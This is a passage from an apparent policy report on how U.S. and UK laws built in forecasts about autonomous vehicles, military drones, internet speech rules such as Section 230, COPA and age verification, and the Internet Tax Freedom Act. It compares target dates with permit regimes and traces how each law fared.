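By 2010 the armed forces had nearly 7,500 drones, up from 167 in 2002, but almost none were of the kind that section 220 described. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2012) lists two Navy unmanned combat aircraft in the inventory, marked "Demonstration Only".

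That total is weak support for the forecast, because it counts a small drone and a stealth bomber as one aircraft each. The House Intelligence Committee estimated that unmanned aircraft had come to make up a third of all military aircraft, and figures on Lawfare, a national security law site, put the share at 41 percent, with 7,494 drones and 10,767 crewed aircraft. But 5,346 of the drones were Ravens, small surveillance aircraft that a soldier can launch by hand, and crewed aircraft still accounted for 92 percent of the Pentagon's spending on aircraft purchases.

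Drones had spread mainly for surveillance and for strikes where the enemy could not easily shoot them down. *U.S. Military Forces in FY 2020*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that the unmanned share of the Air Force's fleet had levelled off at 6 percent. One reason was uncertainty about how to use drones in defended airspace, the role Congress had chosen for them in 2000.

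Military planners did not become more cautious as the failure approached. In 2006 the Pentagon's regular strategy review predicted that 45 percent of the military's future long-range strike force would be unmanned, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, and called for a new land-based strike system by 2018. The Air Force was still developing its next bomber, the B-21, in fiscal 2020.

The ground target failed more completely. The National Academies study had warned in 2002 that the technology for unmanned ground vehicles might not develop quickly enough for the Future Combat System. The Pentagon cancelled that programme in 2009, so the fleet that was to be one-third unmanned was never built. The Army also abandoned a set of sensors and software, begun under the same programme, that was meant to let robots partly drive themselves over rough ground. Congress's audit office, the GAO, reports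 on that decision in *Cancellation of the Army’s Autonomous Navigation System* (2012).

Yet the military's joint robotics office (RS JPO) was still using the goal as a slogan in July 2012, when it offered in its *UGS Roadmap Addendum* to lead the way to "one third of all ground systems unmanned by 2015". Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, later conceded that the Army would fall well short. She called the target "pretty aggressive" and said it had proved too expensive and too technically difficult, although robots were useful for jobs such as dealing with roadside bombs, according to Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet ‘Specific’ Roles, Official Says*.

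Five years after the target date, the Army was still running experiments on whether a programme for robotic combat vehicles was feasible, according to an August 2020 audit quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2025). Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University, told FedScoop that ground operations were especially hard. Cities at war are full of situations missing from a system's training data. An officer on the Army's AI task force agreed that the problem was "not solved".

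Congress attached no consequence to either goal, so the armed forces could miss both without breaking the law. It also tied the ground target to one named programme, so once that programme ended, no one could measure whether the target had been met.

### Nevada and California set conditions

By 2011 Google was testing self-driving cars on public roads, but no state had rules written for them. Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars that June. It required the state's motor vehicle department to write regulations for autonomous vehicles, covering safety standards, insurance and testing. The regulations took effect in March 2012, and the department licensed a Google test car in May.

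California followed with SB 1298, which received 74 votes in favour in the final Assembly vote and passed the Senate 33 to none in its final vote there, according to the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2012). Automotive Fleet reported that Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 25 at Google's headquarters, with company executives beside him.

The California Legislature's *SB 1298* (2012) opens with four findings: companies were developing self-driving cars, the technology had "significant potential" benefits, the companies had operated the cars safely on the state's roads in recent years, and the state wanted the work to continue under suitable safety rules. None predicted when a driverless car would go on sale or how many people would buy one.

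The operative text divided permission into two stages:

- For testing, a manufacturer needed $5 million of insurance and a licensed driver in the driver's seat, watching the road and ready to take over.
- For any other use, it needed approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). It had to certify that it had tested the technology on public roads and that the car met federal safety standards, could alert the operator to a failure, and could stop by itself if nobody took control. A separate recorder had to keep the sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a crash.

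The DMV had to approve an application once it was satisfied that the vehicles were safe and that the manufacturer had met its regulations. For a car with nobody inside, the department could add requirements or insist on a driver. It also had to notify the legislature, and no approval could take effect until 180 days after the application. The legislature also let the DMV write further rules on matters such as the total number of vehicles on the road and the suspension of permits.

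The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog objected that lawmakers had not required Google to get their approval before its cars went from testing to sale (*Google’s Driverless Car Law Poses Threat to Californians’ Safety and Privacy*, Digital Dealer, 2012). An update power has this drawback. The legislature could still pass another law after the notice arrived, but the decision no longer depended on its doing so.

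SB 1298 did contain one date, a deadline of January 1, 2015 for the DMV to adopt its regulations. The deadline was based on the assumption that officials would know by then how to judge a car without a driver, but they did not. Rules for testing with a driver took effect in September 2014, but the rules for driverless cars did not take effect until April 2018, more than three years late.

The delay did little visible damage because, in the meantime, the law let companies keep testing with a driver and barred the public from buying or riding in a driverless car without an approval that did not yet exist. The technology was also late. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, received California's first permit to test without a driver in October 2018. If the cars had been ready in 2015, the missed deadline would have kept a working product off the road.

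In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, then hit her and dragged her along the road. Within the month, the DMV used its power to suspend the company's driverless permits, without having to wait for the legislature or argue about whether the forecasts of 2012 had been right.

Some of the drafting still assumed, wrongly, that the people using autonomous vehicles would be the ones who bought them. The legislature required manufacturers to tell the purchaser what information the vehicle collected, but the first driverless cars that ordinary Californians used were taxis, whose passengers don't buy the vehicle.

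### Rising limits in the SELF DRIVE Act

Company executives predicted most of the dates that were circulating while legislators worked on these laws. None of the forecasts below became part of an American statute, but Google co-founder Sergey Brin made his at the signing of SB 1298.

| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened driverless rides to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
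| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | Nissan would sell affordable self-driving cars by 2020 | It sold driver-assistance systems |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | A car with no steering wheel or pedals would be carrying paying passengers in 2021 | Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | The trip did not take place by then |

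Brin's forecast missed by about three years, if a service in one metropolitan area counts. The forecasts of mass-produced cars did much worse.

Federal law also restricted Ford's plan. Federal safety standards were written on the assumption that every car had a human driver, so a manufacturer that wanted to leave out the steering wheel or brake pedal needed an exemption. By statute, an exempt manufacturer could sell no more than 2,500 such vehicles in any 12-month period.

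The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed by voice vote in September 2017, would have raised that limit in steps. Each manufacturer could have sold up to 25,000 exempt vehicles in the first year, 50,000 in the second, and 100,000 in each of the third and fourth, for a total of 275,000, compared with 10,000 over four years under the existing rule. The schedule was an implicit forecast that a company might need ten times the old limit in the first year and forty times by the third.

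The bill passed the House easily and then stalled in the Senate, where a similar bill, the AV START Act, had cleared committee. Several Democratic senators refused to let it through without a full debate. The main dispute was over preemption. Both bills would have stopped states from regulating the design and performance of automated vehicles, and critics said this would remove state rules before any federal standard existed to replace them. Senators also wanted to protect passengers' right to sue, which companies could limit by requiring private arbitration. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Late that year supporters tried and failed to attach the measure to other legislation, and both bills lapsed in January 2019.

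The higher limits would have made little difference in the years they covered. General Motors asked in 2018 for permission to sell a car without a steering wheel and later withdrew the request. Nuro, which makes small delivery vehicles, received an exemption in 2020 within the existing limit. Waymo did not need an exemption because it put its equipment on ordinary cars and kept the steering wheel. Its fleet at the end of 2025 was roughly 2,500 to 3,000 cars, about as many as the old limit would have allowed an exempt manufacturer to sell in a year.

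An exaggerated forecast does little harm when a legislature uses it to set an exemption limit. The limit permits sales without requiring them, so if it is too high, it is never reached. The risk comes from whatever else the legislature grants because of the same forecast. Here that was preemption, which would have taken effect however few cars the companies built.

### Driverless services and the law in 2026

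Driverless taxis are now a regular business in some cities. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The Chinese company Baidu had passed 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Such services barely existed in 2020, and they still account for a tiny share of car journeys.

House members introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in early 2026. It would raise the exemption limit from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year at once, rather than in yearly steps as the 2017 bill proposed. It would also require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that the driving system is safe enough for its intended use. The new limit still rests on an estimate of demand, but the safety case requirement would apply regardless of how many vehicles a company sold.

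In November 2017 Philip Hammond, then Britain's chancellor, said the government wanted fully driverless cars on the roads by 2021. Parliament did not write that date into law. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up a system for authorizing vehicles, under safety principles that must aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each authorized vehicle drives, and a person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the system is in control. The act also requires the government to monitor how authorized vehicles perform and publish annual reports.

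Ministers set most of the act's timetable, deciding by regulation when its main provisions take effect. They have aimed for the second half of 2027, and in June 2025 they announced that they would bring forward small pilots of taxi- and bus-like services to spring 2026. If the full system is delayed, they can change its date without asking Parliament to amend the act. But a government that loses interest can also leave the provisions unused for years.

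### What the early forecasts cost

The largest known losses fell on companies that had believed the forecasts, many of which they had made themselves. General Motors spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion on Argo AI. No statute had required either company to make these investments.

The public cost of the two dated laws was smaller and harder to measure. The automated-highway programme used research money and several years of engineers' time, partly on a public demonstration, but it also produced work on sensors, safety and traffic flow that the Transportation Research Board thought worth preserving. The $100 million reserved in 2000 paid for demonstrations that the military might have wanted anyway. As with nanotechnology, the damage was limited because Congress was funding research and nobody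 outside the government had to meet the targets.

The permit laws held up better than the laws that set target dates. California's two-stage permit system was written five and a half years before the state had driverless rules, and it still made sense when the cars came late and when one of them injured someone. The 1997 and 2015 goals were useless once their dates had passed, and the 1997 goal had already done some harm by drawing attention to a demonstration. Under other laws with numerical targets, agencies have corrected for bad forecasts by adjusting a quota every year, but section 220 gave no one that job.

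The comparison is a little unfair, because Congress was trying to bring a technology into existence, which a permit condition cannot do, while California was regulating cars that companies had already built. A date can concentrate money and effort, which is presumably why Congress set one. Without it, the 1997 San Diego demonstration probably would not have happened.

Permit laws also leave the hardest judgment to an agency. SB 1298 required the DMV to decide whether a car was "safe to operate on public roads" without defining how safe a car had to be, and the department took years to work out what evidence it wanted. A legislature that passes such a law doesn't have to guess when the technology will arrive, but it needs an agency with enough expertise to judge whether an applicant's vehicle is safe.

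## Internet speech law: the findings of 1996 and 1998

Congress first legislated on internet speech in 1996. It gave no agency the job of judging the technology, whereas California's legislature could ask a motor vehicle department to judge whether a driverless car was safe. The 1996 law contained two rules that relied on different ideas of what technology could do. One made it a crime to expose children to indecent material online, which made sense only if senders could tell how old their audience was. The other, Section 230, protected online services from lawsuits over what other people posted, and its sponsors expected filtering software to protect children. The Supreme Court struck down most of the first rule within 17 months, but Section 230 is still in force.

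### Two answers in one statute

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 dealt mainly with telephone companies, cable and broadcasting. Congressional committees held extensive hearings on six of its seven titles, but not on Title V, the Communications Decency Act (CDA). Members of Congress added the CDA's provisions after the hearings had ended or during floor debate, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Reno v. American Civil Liberties Union* (1997).

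The criminal provisions came from an amendment by Senator James Exon. They set a penalty of up to two years in prison for knowingly sending an indecent message to someone under 18, or for displaying "patently offensive" sexual material where a minor could see it. The Senate held its first hearing on the subject only after voting. At the hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy complained that his colleagues had voted "willy-nilly" after an hour or so of discussion.

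Some House members thought parents could already "child-proof the family computer" with products on sale, and they proposed a substitute for Exon's amendment. Congress enacted both, and the substitute became Section 230. Cox (2020) recalls writing it in 1995, as a Republican congressman, with Ron Wyden, a Democrat who later introduced the Senate's nanotechnology bill.

Section 230 was a response to a New York ruling of May 1995 against Prodigy, an online service whose users posted messages on bulletin boards. According to the Supreme Court in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the judge held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher for defamatory posts because it had promoted itself as a family-oriented network that screened out inappropriate content. A service that screened nothing would have been safer. Section 230 removed this penalty for screening by barring courts from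 treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, and from holding it liable for restricting, in good faith, material it considers objectionable.

### The five findings in Section 230

Section 230 opens with five findings, which were enacted as part of the law and remain in the U.S. Code under the title *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Only the second explicitly refers to the future.

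1. Congress called the "rapidly developing array" of online services an extraordinary advance in the availability of educational and informational resources. This was a fair description and it still holds, though it suggests a medium devoted mainly to learning. Watching videos is now among the commonest things American teenagers do online.
2. Users had "a great degree of control" over the information they received, and might have even more as technology developed. The first half was accurate. In 1996 people reached a web page by typing its address, searching or following a link, and the judges in *Reno* thought it unlikely that anyone would open a sexually explicit site by accident. The second half is a forecast, and it was only partly right. People have better tools for blocking what they don't want, but large platforms now choose much of what each user sees.
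3. The internet offered "a true diversity of political discourse", along with cultural and intellectual opportunities. This is partly a description and partly an opinion. It holds if diversity means that almost anyone can publish. People who think a few companies decide which speech gets an audience would dispute it.
4. Online services had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation". As history, this remains true. The finding also implies that light regulation helped to cause the growth and would go on doing so, which Congress did not try to prove. It no longer describes the present so well, since at least 22 states now require age checks for sexual material online.
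5. Americans were relying increasingly on interactive media for politics, education, culture and entertainment. Congress was describing a trend, and the trend continued. In 2024, 93 percent of American teenagers reported using the internet several times a day.

Cox made a bolder prediction in the House debate, saying that filtering technology was "very quickly becoming available", but that forecast appears only in the record. The legal protection in Section 230 depends on neither his speech nor the findings. A court applying the section doesn't ask whether users have much control over what they see or whether parents have a working filter, so those predictions could fail without changing anyone's rights.

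### *Reno* and the age checks of 1996

The CDA's criminal provisions depended much more heavily on the state of technology. Congress made no detailed findings to support them, and the Supreme Court counted that against them. The trial judges had made 410 findings, 356 of which both sides agreed on. Because the CDA restricted speech based on its content, the government could not rely on the deference that saved the cable rules. It had to show that no less restrictive measure would protect children equally well.

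Congress had included a defence for anyone who took effective steps to keep minors out, "including any method which is feasible under available technology". A publisher could also qualify by asking for a credit card or an adult access code. The reference to available technology would have let the defence expand without an amendment as age checks improved, but in 1996 most speakers had no method they could use.

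The trial judges found no effective way to determine the age of people using e-mail, newsgroups or chat rooms. Websites could check a credit card, but only during a purchase or through a paid verification agency, and the cost would have forced many non-commercial sites to close. Commercial pornographers already used adult passwords, though the government offered no evidence that the person typing one was over 18. One of the trial judges thought these businesses would be "relatively unaffected", so the burden would have fallen mostly on people such as museum curators and health campaigners.

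The government also suggested that speakers could tag indecent material so that software would block it, but the software to read the tags did not exist.

Congress had relied on age checks that most speakers could not use, but the justices did accept one prediction, about filters. In 1996, filters could block known sites and suggestive words but could not recognize explicit images. The trial judges nevertheless found that a reasonably effective method for parents would "soon be widely available", and the Court treated this finding as part of the evidence for a less restrictive alternative.

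Justice O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist, thought Congress could set aside adult zones online once websites could reliably screen visitors by age. But she judged the CDA by the internet as it was in 1997 and agreed that most of it was invalid.

### The 1998 act and its commission

Congress tried again in October 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which the Supreme Court confused in its 2025 opinion with a law on children's online privacy from the same year. COPA was narrower than the CDA because it applied only to people who posted material on the web for commercial purposes, and to material "harmful to minors", which Congress defined by adapting the legal test for obscenity to children. The penalties, as the Court summarized them, included a $50,000 fine and six months in prison. Publishers again had a defence if they asked for a credit card or took other reasonable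 measures "feasible under available technology".

This time Congress wrote findings into the law. It acknowledged that industry had developed parental controls, but found that these had not provided a national solution. It also found that a prohibition combined with legal defences was "currently" the most effective and least restrictive way to protect children. That finding repeated the terms of the legal test the CDA had failed, and the word "currently" limited it to the technology of 1998.

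The same act created a commission to check the claim. According to the COPA Commission's executive summary, Congress asked the commission to evaluate the accessibility, cost and effectiveness of protective technologies, and their possible effects on privacy, free speech and law enforcement. Congress had decided which approach was best before it asked for the comparison, much as in 2000 it would set the dates for unmanned military vehicles before it asked for a plan.

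Congressional leaders appointed 16 members of the COPA Commission from industry, and three government agencies each sent a representative, according to IT Law Wiki's *Commission on Online Child Protection*. In a statement on the commission's website (COPA Commission, 2000), one commissioner thanked the companies that had provided funds "when the Congress did not". The commission presented its final report on October 20, 2000.

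The COPA Commission's *Age Verification Systems* chapter describes drawbacks to both main kinds of age check. Credit-card checks could keep minors away from some material, but some children could get a card, and it was unclear how the system would apply to foreign sites. Adult ID numbers issued by an independent company generally worked on the sites that used them. Neither method could block access to chat, newsgroups or instant messaging. Both imposed high costs on publishers, put users' privacy at risk, and could deter adults who did not want to identify themselves.

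According to one of its members, the COPA Commission favoured public education, more prosecutions, better filters and voluntary labelling. It did not recommend new legislation. The panel was drawn from industry and had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its objections about cost and coverage matched the judges' findings in *Reno*.

### *Ashcroft* and a record five years old

A trial judge blocked COPA soon after it passed, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court twice. The second time, in *Ashcroft v. ACLU*, the Supreme Court (2004) left the injunction in place because the government had not shown that COPA would protect children better than encouraging parents to install filters. The majority cited the commission's conclusion that filters were more effective than age checks.

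The trial judge had made his findings in 1999, and the justices observed that the record, by then more than five years old, "does not reflect current technological reality". They declined to guess at the new facts and sent the case back so that both sides could offer fresh evidence, as Holmes had done with the Washington rent controls in 1924. COPA remained blocked in the meantime, so the delay favoured publishers over the government.

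The vote was five to four, and *Ashcroft v. ACLU II* (2004), a commentary in the Cato Supreme Court Review, said the justices would almost certainly hear the case a third time. But after a trial, the lower courts again ruled against COPA, and in 2009 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. By then, more than ten years had passed since Congress described the "currently" best method, and the government had never been able to enforce the law.

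### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

In 2023 Texas passed its own age-check law. It covers commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. These sites must verify that visitors are adults, using government identification or "transactional data" such as job or mortgage records. A site that knowingly fails to do so faces penalties of up to $10,000 a day.

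The Supreme Court upheld the Texas law in June 2025 by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, described the CDA and COPA as bans. Under COPA, prosecutors could charge a publisher who had checked every visitor's age, and the publisher then had to raise the checks as a defence. Under the Texas law, the state has to prove that a site failed to check. Thomas reasoned that the law burdened adults only incidentally, so he applied intermediate scrutiny, the more lenient test from the cable cases. Under that test, it no longer mattered whether filters would work as well.

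Thomas also argued that the earlier rulings concerned a different internet. In 1999 only two in five American households were online, mostly through slow dial-up connections. In 2019 a single pornographic site published 1.36 million hours of new material, and by 2024, 95 percent of teenagers had access to a smartphone. The justices who decided *Reno* and *Ashcroft*, Thomas wrote, "could not have conceived of these developments". He did not overrule either case, but he limited both to the kind of law and the circumstances they had addressed.

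The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* also links the older rulings to the technology of their time, when online age checks did not appear to be the least restrictive option. Yet the methods Texas allows are old. The trial judge in the COPA case found in 1999 that users of tens of thousands of pornographic sites already proved their age by sending a copy of a passport or driving licence to a verification service. Thomas cited this finding to show that the Texas methods were well established, and left open whether sites could use newer ones such as face scans. Children's access to pornography had changed enormously since 1999 and the legal test had become easier to pass, but the basic ability to check an ID online had existed throughout.

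Websites now use such checks more widely. KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026), from an institute at Georgetown University, describes complex systems that are only now entering wide use on the internet. Liu and Scheffler (2026) sort the common methods into submitting an ID, estimating age from a face, and presenting a digital credential. They find tensions between certainty, convenience for businesses and consumers, and protection of personal data. The commission identified much the same trade-offs in 2000.

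Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, agreed that technology had changed. She thought this could affect whether Texas's law passed strict scrutiny, for instance if filters no longer worked as well as age checks, but not which test applied. She added that the law might well pass. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that had been a plaintiff in *Reno*, objected that the internet's growth strengthens the case against age checks, because they now burden far more adults and lawful speech.

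Kagan's view fits better with how the Court handled *Ashcroft*. If old facts about technology are unreliable, a court can ask for new ones, as the Court did in 2004. The majority instead used the new facts to help explain why the old standard did not apply, and so avoided comparing filters with age checks on current evidence.

### The dispute over Section 230

Section 230 has avoided this kind of litigation because it protects online services from liability and does not punish anyone for speaking. Its critics mostly make their case to Congress. According to Cox, sponsors of bills to amend it in 2019–2021 argued that court decisions and the conduct of large platforms had distorted its original purpose. Their argument has some force, because Congress was responding to a ruling about a bulletin board and titled the provision "Online Family Empowerment". It now protects companies whose software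 selects and ranks what people see, a kind of service the findings do not describe.

Defenders answer that Congress never limited the law to bulletin boards. It protects any "interactive computer service", and the main question is who provided the information. A judge can ask that about a video site as easily as about a message board. According to a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, platforms without Section 230 would either severely restrict users' posts or stop moderating them. Most of today's online services, according to the same statement, would be hard to imagine in anything like their current form. The *Prodigy* ruling gives the first prediction some support. The second, like the forecast behind the cable rules, is hard to test once the law is in force.

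General wording only partly explains why Section 230 lasted. The defences in the CDA and COPA were at least as adaptable, since they covered any method feasible with available technology, yet neither law survived. Vague wording in a criminal law scares people into silence and gives them a reason to sue, while in a grant of immunity it lets new companies claim the protection, which gives them a strong reason to defend it.

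Some lawmakers now want to end the protection. In 2024 the Republican and Democratic leaders of a House committee proposed that Section 230 expire at the end of 2025, hoping the deadline would force agreement on a replacement. Congress did not adopt the proposal. Senator Marsha Blackburn's 2026 draft AI bill would repeal Section 230. The bill is called the "TRUMP AMERICA AI Act", short for *The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act*. The repeal is in section 302, under Title III, the "Sunset Section 230 Act".

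Other parts of the draft show how far the assumptions of 1996 have weakened. One provision would require platforms to let users see "unmanipulated content", which would hardly be necessary if users still had the control Congress described in the second finding. Another calls for a study of age verification, 26 years after the commission delivered its own study.

The draft also defines an AI chatbot as an "interactive computer service or software application" that produces new content. The term "interactive computer service" comes from Section 230, whose protection covers only information that someone else provided. A chatbot composes its own replies, so it may qualify as an interactive computer service and still fall outside the protection.

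### A wrong forecast, or none?

The CDA and COPA are best described as premature forecasts. Congress assumed that online publishers could sort adults from children at a tolerable cost, and in 1996 most of them could not. Texas later based a law on a similar assumption and won in court. The comparison is imperfect because Texas regulated a narrower group of websites than the CDA did. Texas also wrote the age check into the offence, which might have helped COPA too.

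By contrast, the operative text of Section 230 contains no forecast, so its protection does not depend on any date, quantity or technical capability turning out as expected. The findings contain one vague prediction, about user control, which was partly right. The sponsors expected the law to protect mainly services that screened out material unsuitable for families, but it became just as important to services that screened very little.

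Section 230 was durable because it did not depend on a forecast, but this also meant that a failed prediction would never force Congress to revisit it. Congress included no review or sunset clause that might have forced it to do so. By contrast, its 1998 ban on certain internet taxes had an expiry date.

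## Internet taxes: a temporary ban that became permanent

The U.S. Congress' *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998) barred new state and local taxes on internet access for three years. It temporarily preempted state law, as members of Congress later proposed to do with state AI laws. Congress wanted time to settle on a lasting tax rule and set up a commission to supply the evidence. The commission could not agree on the hardest questions, but Congress extended the ban eight times and made it permanent in 2016.

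### What the act barred

Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, who wrote Section 230, also led the campaign for this act. They had identified more than 30,000 jurisdictions that could try to tax online commerce, according to *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1998), a law firm's newsletter. President Clinton signed the act on October 21, 1998, as part of a large spending law.

The law barred states and cities from taxing internet access, so they could not add sales tax to the monthly fee that a household paid its provider. It also barred them from imposing "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. A tax is multiple if two states charge it on the same sale and neither gives credit for the other's. It is discriminatory if, for example, a state taxes a book at a higher rate on a shop's website than in the shop, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016)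 explains.

A grandfather clause exempted any state that had already imposed and enforced an access tax before October 1, 1998. Thirteen states qualified at first. Congress denied the ban's protection to commercial websites that showed material harmful to minors without checking visitors' ages. The age checks it accepted were much the same as those in COPA.

The part of the *Internet Tax Freedom Act* that contains the ban has no findings, at least as printed in 2005. The ban's three-year term implied a forecast that Congress would know by 2001 how to tax the internet. The Senate Finance Committee had proposed two years. A House committee's version combined a three-year ban with a section on expedited consideration of the commission's recommendations, but the enacted text omits that section.

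Explicit predictions appeared only in speeches. In April 1999 the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott, cited a forecast that nearly 15 million households would shop online that year (U.S. Senate, *Appointment*, 1999). A congressman later put the number at more than 17 million.

### The commission that could not reach 13 votes

The Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce had 19 members: three from the federal government, eight from state and local government, and eight from business and consumer groups. It had 18 months to study and report on the taxation of internet sales.

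The commission lost nearly half that time before it first met in June 1999, ten months before its deadline. Congressional leaders argued for six months over its membership, until the head of the software company Netscape gave up his seat to a county commissioner, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Internet Tax Panel to Start Work Next Month* (1999). Afzali's *Electronic Commerce, Internet Tax Panel Off To Slow Start* (1999) reported that Congress had also provided no money, although the commission's members thought they needed $1.7 million.

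The act required two-thirds of the members, or 13 votes, to support any finding or recommendation before it could go into the report. In March 2000 the main package on sales taxes received 11 votes in favour and one against, with seven abstentions. The three federal members, who had abstained on almost everything, had enough votes between them to reach 13.

Participants disagreed about who was to blame. At a hearing that April, printed as the House Commerce Committee's *The Report of the Advisory Commission on Electronic Commerce* (2000), the committee's chairman accused the abstainers of hiding a plan to tax the internet behind complaints about procedure. The U.S. Treasury replied that the states had offered concessions on when a distant seller must collect sales tax, but only as part of an overall compromise that the commission's chairman and his allies would not accept.

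The commission voted 10 to 8 to send its report to Congress, according to InternetNews' *Taxing Commission Approves Report to Congress*. Some proposals had won two-thirds support. The report included the sales-tax proposals as majority views, not formal recommendations, according to the text published by the Michael O. Leavitt Center.

Representative John Dingell said at the hearing that Congress had wanted a two-thirds majority so that it could rely on the result as a consensus. That makes sense for recommendations, but the act applied the same rule to findings of fact. Members who disagreed about policy could therefore also keep the evidence out of the formal report.

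### Eight extensions

The table shows each change to the ban's expiry date. Sources differ on the first date. The Congressional Research Service's 2016 brief gives October 1, 2001, while its 2007 report and Nellen's *Federal Internet Tax Freedom Act* (1999) give October 21.

| Enacted | Ban ran until | Lapse beforehand | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 21, 1998 | October 21, 2001 | – | Original ban |
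| November 28, 2001 | November 1, 2003 | 38 days | Date only |
| December 3, 2004 | November 1, 2007 | 13 months | Covered broadband over telephone lines (DSL); let states tax internet phone calls |
| October 31, 2007 | November 1, 2014 | None | New definition of access; no exemption for states that had dropped their taxes |
| 2014 | December 11, 2014 | None | Date only |
| December 16, 2014 | October 1, 2015 | Possibly 5 days | Date only |
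| 2015 | December 11, 2015 | None recorded | Date only |
| 2015 | December 22, 2015 | None recorded | Date only |
| 2015 | October 1, 2016 | None recorded | Date only |
| February 24, 2016 | No expiry | None | Ban permanent; exemption for existing taxes to end June 30, 2020 |

The five-day gap in December 2014 may not have been a real lapse, since Congress was passing stopgap spending laws at the time.

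When Congress first renewed the ban, in 2001, it changed only the expiration date. It had the commission's divided report and the testimony from the 2000 hearing. Online sales had made up $5.3 billion of the $821.2 billion that Americans spent at retailers in the last quarter of 1999, or about 0.6 percent. A study submitted for the record argued that the internet had not significantly reduced state revenue in 1998.

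Congress had much more information by the second renewal. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Internet Tax Non-Discrimination Act of 2003* (2003) reported that the share of households with internet access had risen from 26 percent in 1998 to an estimated 64 percent in 2002, though only 15 percent had broadband. Online shopping had reached 1.5 percent of retail sales. The committee concluded that the ban should be permanent. It treated the growth since 1998 as progress to protect, and the remaining gap with telephone service, which 95 percent of households had, as a reason to keep taxes away. Because both growth and a shortfall counted in favor of the ban, almost any figure would have supported it.

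By 2004, some states had begun to tax DSL by classing it as a telephone service. *Congress Bans States from Taxing Internet Access* (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2004) counted 27 such states, while a senator quoted in *Bush Signs 'Net Access Tax Moratorium* (Mark, 2004) put the number at about 18. The act's definition of internet access had allowed this. Congress rewrote the definition, gave states until November 2005 to stop taxing DSL, and asked the GAO to study the ban's effects on state revenue and the spread of broadband.

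The GAO published two reports in 2006, in time for the third renewal. One found that the effect on revenue would vary by state. The other found that broadband was already widespread but that rural gaps were hard to measure. Congress held months of hearings in 2007 and made several substantive changes, according to The Tax Adviser (2015). InternetNews' *Congress, Taxes and Broadband* reported that the seven-year term was a compromise, because state and local governments supported only a temporary ban.

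Congress then extended the ban five times in 2014 and 2015, mostly inside laws that funded the government, and once for only 11 days. It had new evidence about the effect on state revenue but made no visible use of it. In 2003 the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that ending the exemption would cost as many as ten states between $80 million and $120 million a year. By 2014 seven states were collecting $563 million from access taxes. *No Justification for Permanently Banning Sales Taxes on Internet Access Charges*, a paper from the Washington research institute CBPP, estimated that all states together might lose $7 billion a year under a permanent ban.

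There was also reason to doubt that the ban still brought many people online. It subsidized rich households as well as poor ones, and only about 6 percent of adults who stayed offline in 2013 gave the cost of access as their reason. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless argues that the ban probably did some good, because each new user makes the internet more valuable to the others.

Congress made the ban permanent in a bill mainly about customs and trade, which the Senate passed 75 to 20, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Congress enacts permanent ban on state and local internet taxes* (2016). The clause that did this, reprinted in Taxgirl's *Congress Makes Internet Access Tax Ban Permanent* (2016), deleted the words that gave the start and end dates.

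### Sales tax on online purchases

Under the act, states could still charge their ordinary sales tax on a book or a computer bought over the internet, though many people thought the act made online shopping tax-free. States had difficulty collecting the tax because the Supreme Court had held in *Quill Corp. v. North Dakota* (1992) that a state could not make a retailer collect it unless the retailer had a physical presence in the state. Buyers were supposed to pay an equivalent "use tax" themselves, but few did.

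Donald Bruce and William Fox, economists at the University of Tennessee, produced the best-known forecasts of the lost revenue. In a 2004 study commissioned by state governors and legislators, they estimated that the loss was $15.5 billion in 2003 and would roughly double by 2008, according to Governing's *Update Revenue Losses*. In *State and Local Government Sales Tax Revenue Losses from Electronic Commerce*, Bruce, Fox and Luna (2009) cut the 2008 figure to $7.7 billion, a quarter of what the earlier study had implied.

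| Study | Loss in 2003 | Loss in 2008 | Loss in 2012 | Loss in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | $15.5 billion | about $31 billion | – | – |
| 2009 | – | $7.7 billion | $11.4 billion | – |
| 2013 | – | – | $11.5 billion | $17.4 billion |

In 2004 the economists expected $1.7 trillion of electronic sales in 2008, and in 2009 they raised that figure to $2.7 trillion. But they had underestimated the share of sales between businesses, which was about 93 percent. Only 13 percent of those sales were taxable, compared with 70 percent of sales to consumers. Businesses also paid more of the use tax they owed than the economists had assumed. Part of the reduction in their estimate was deliberate, because the 2009 study aimed for a lower bound.

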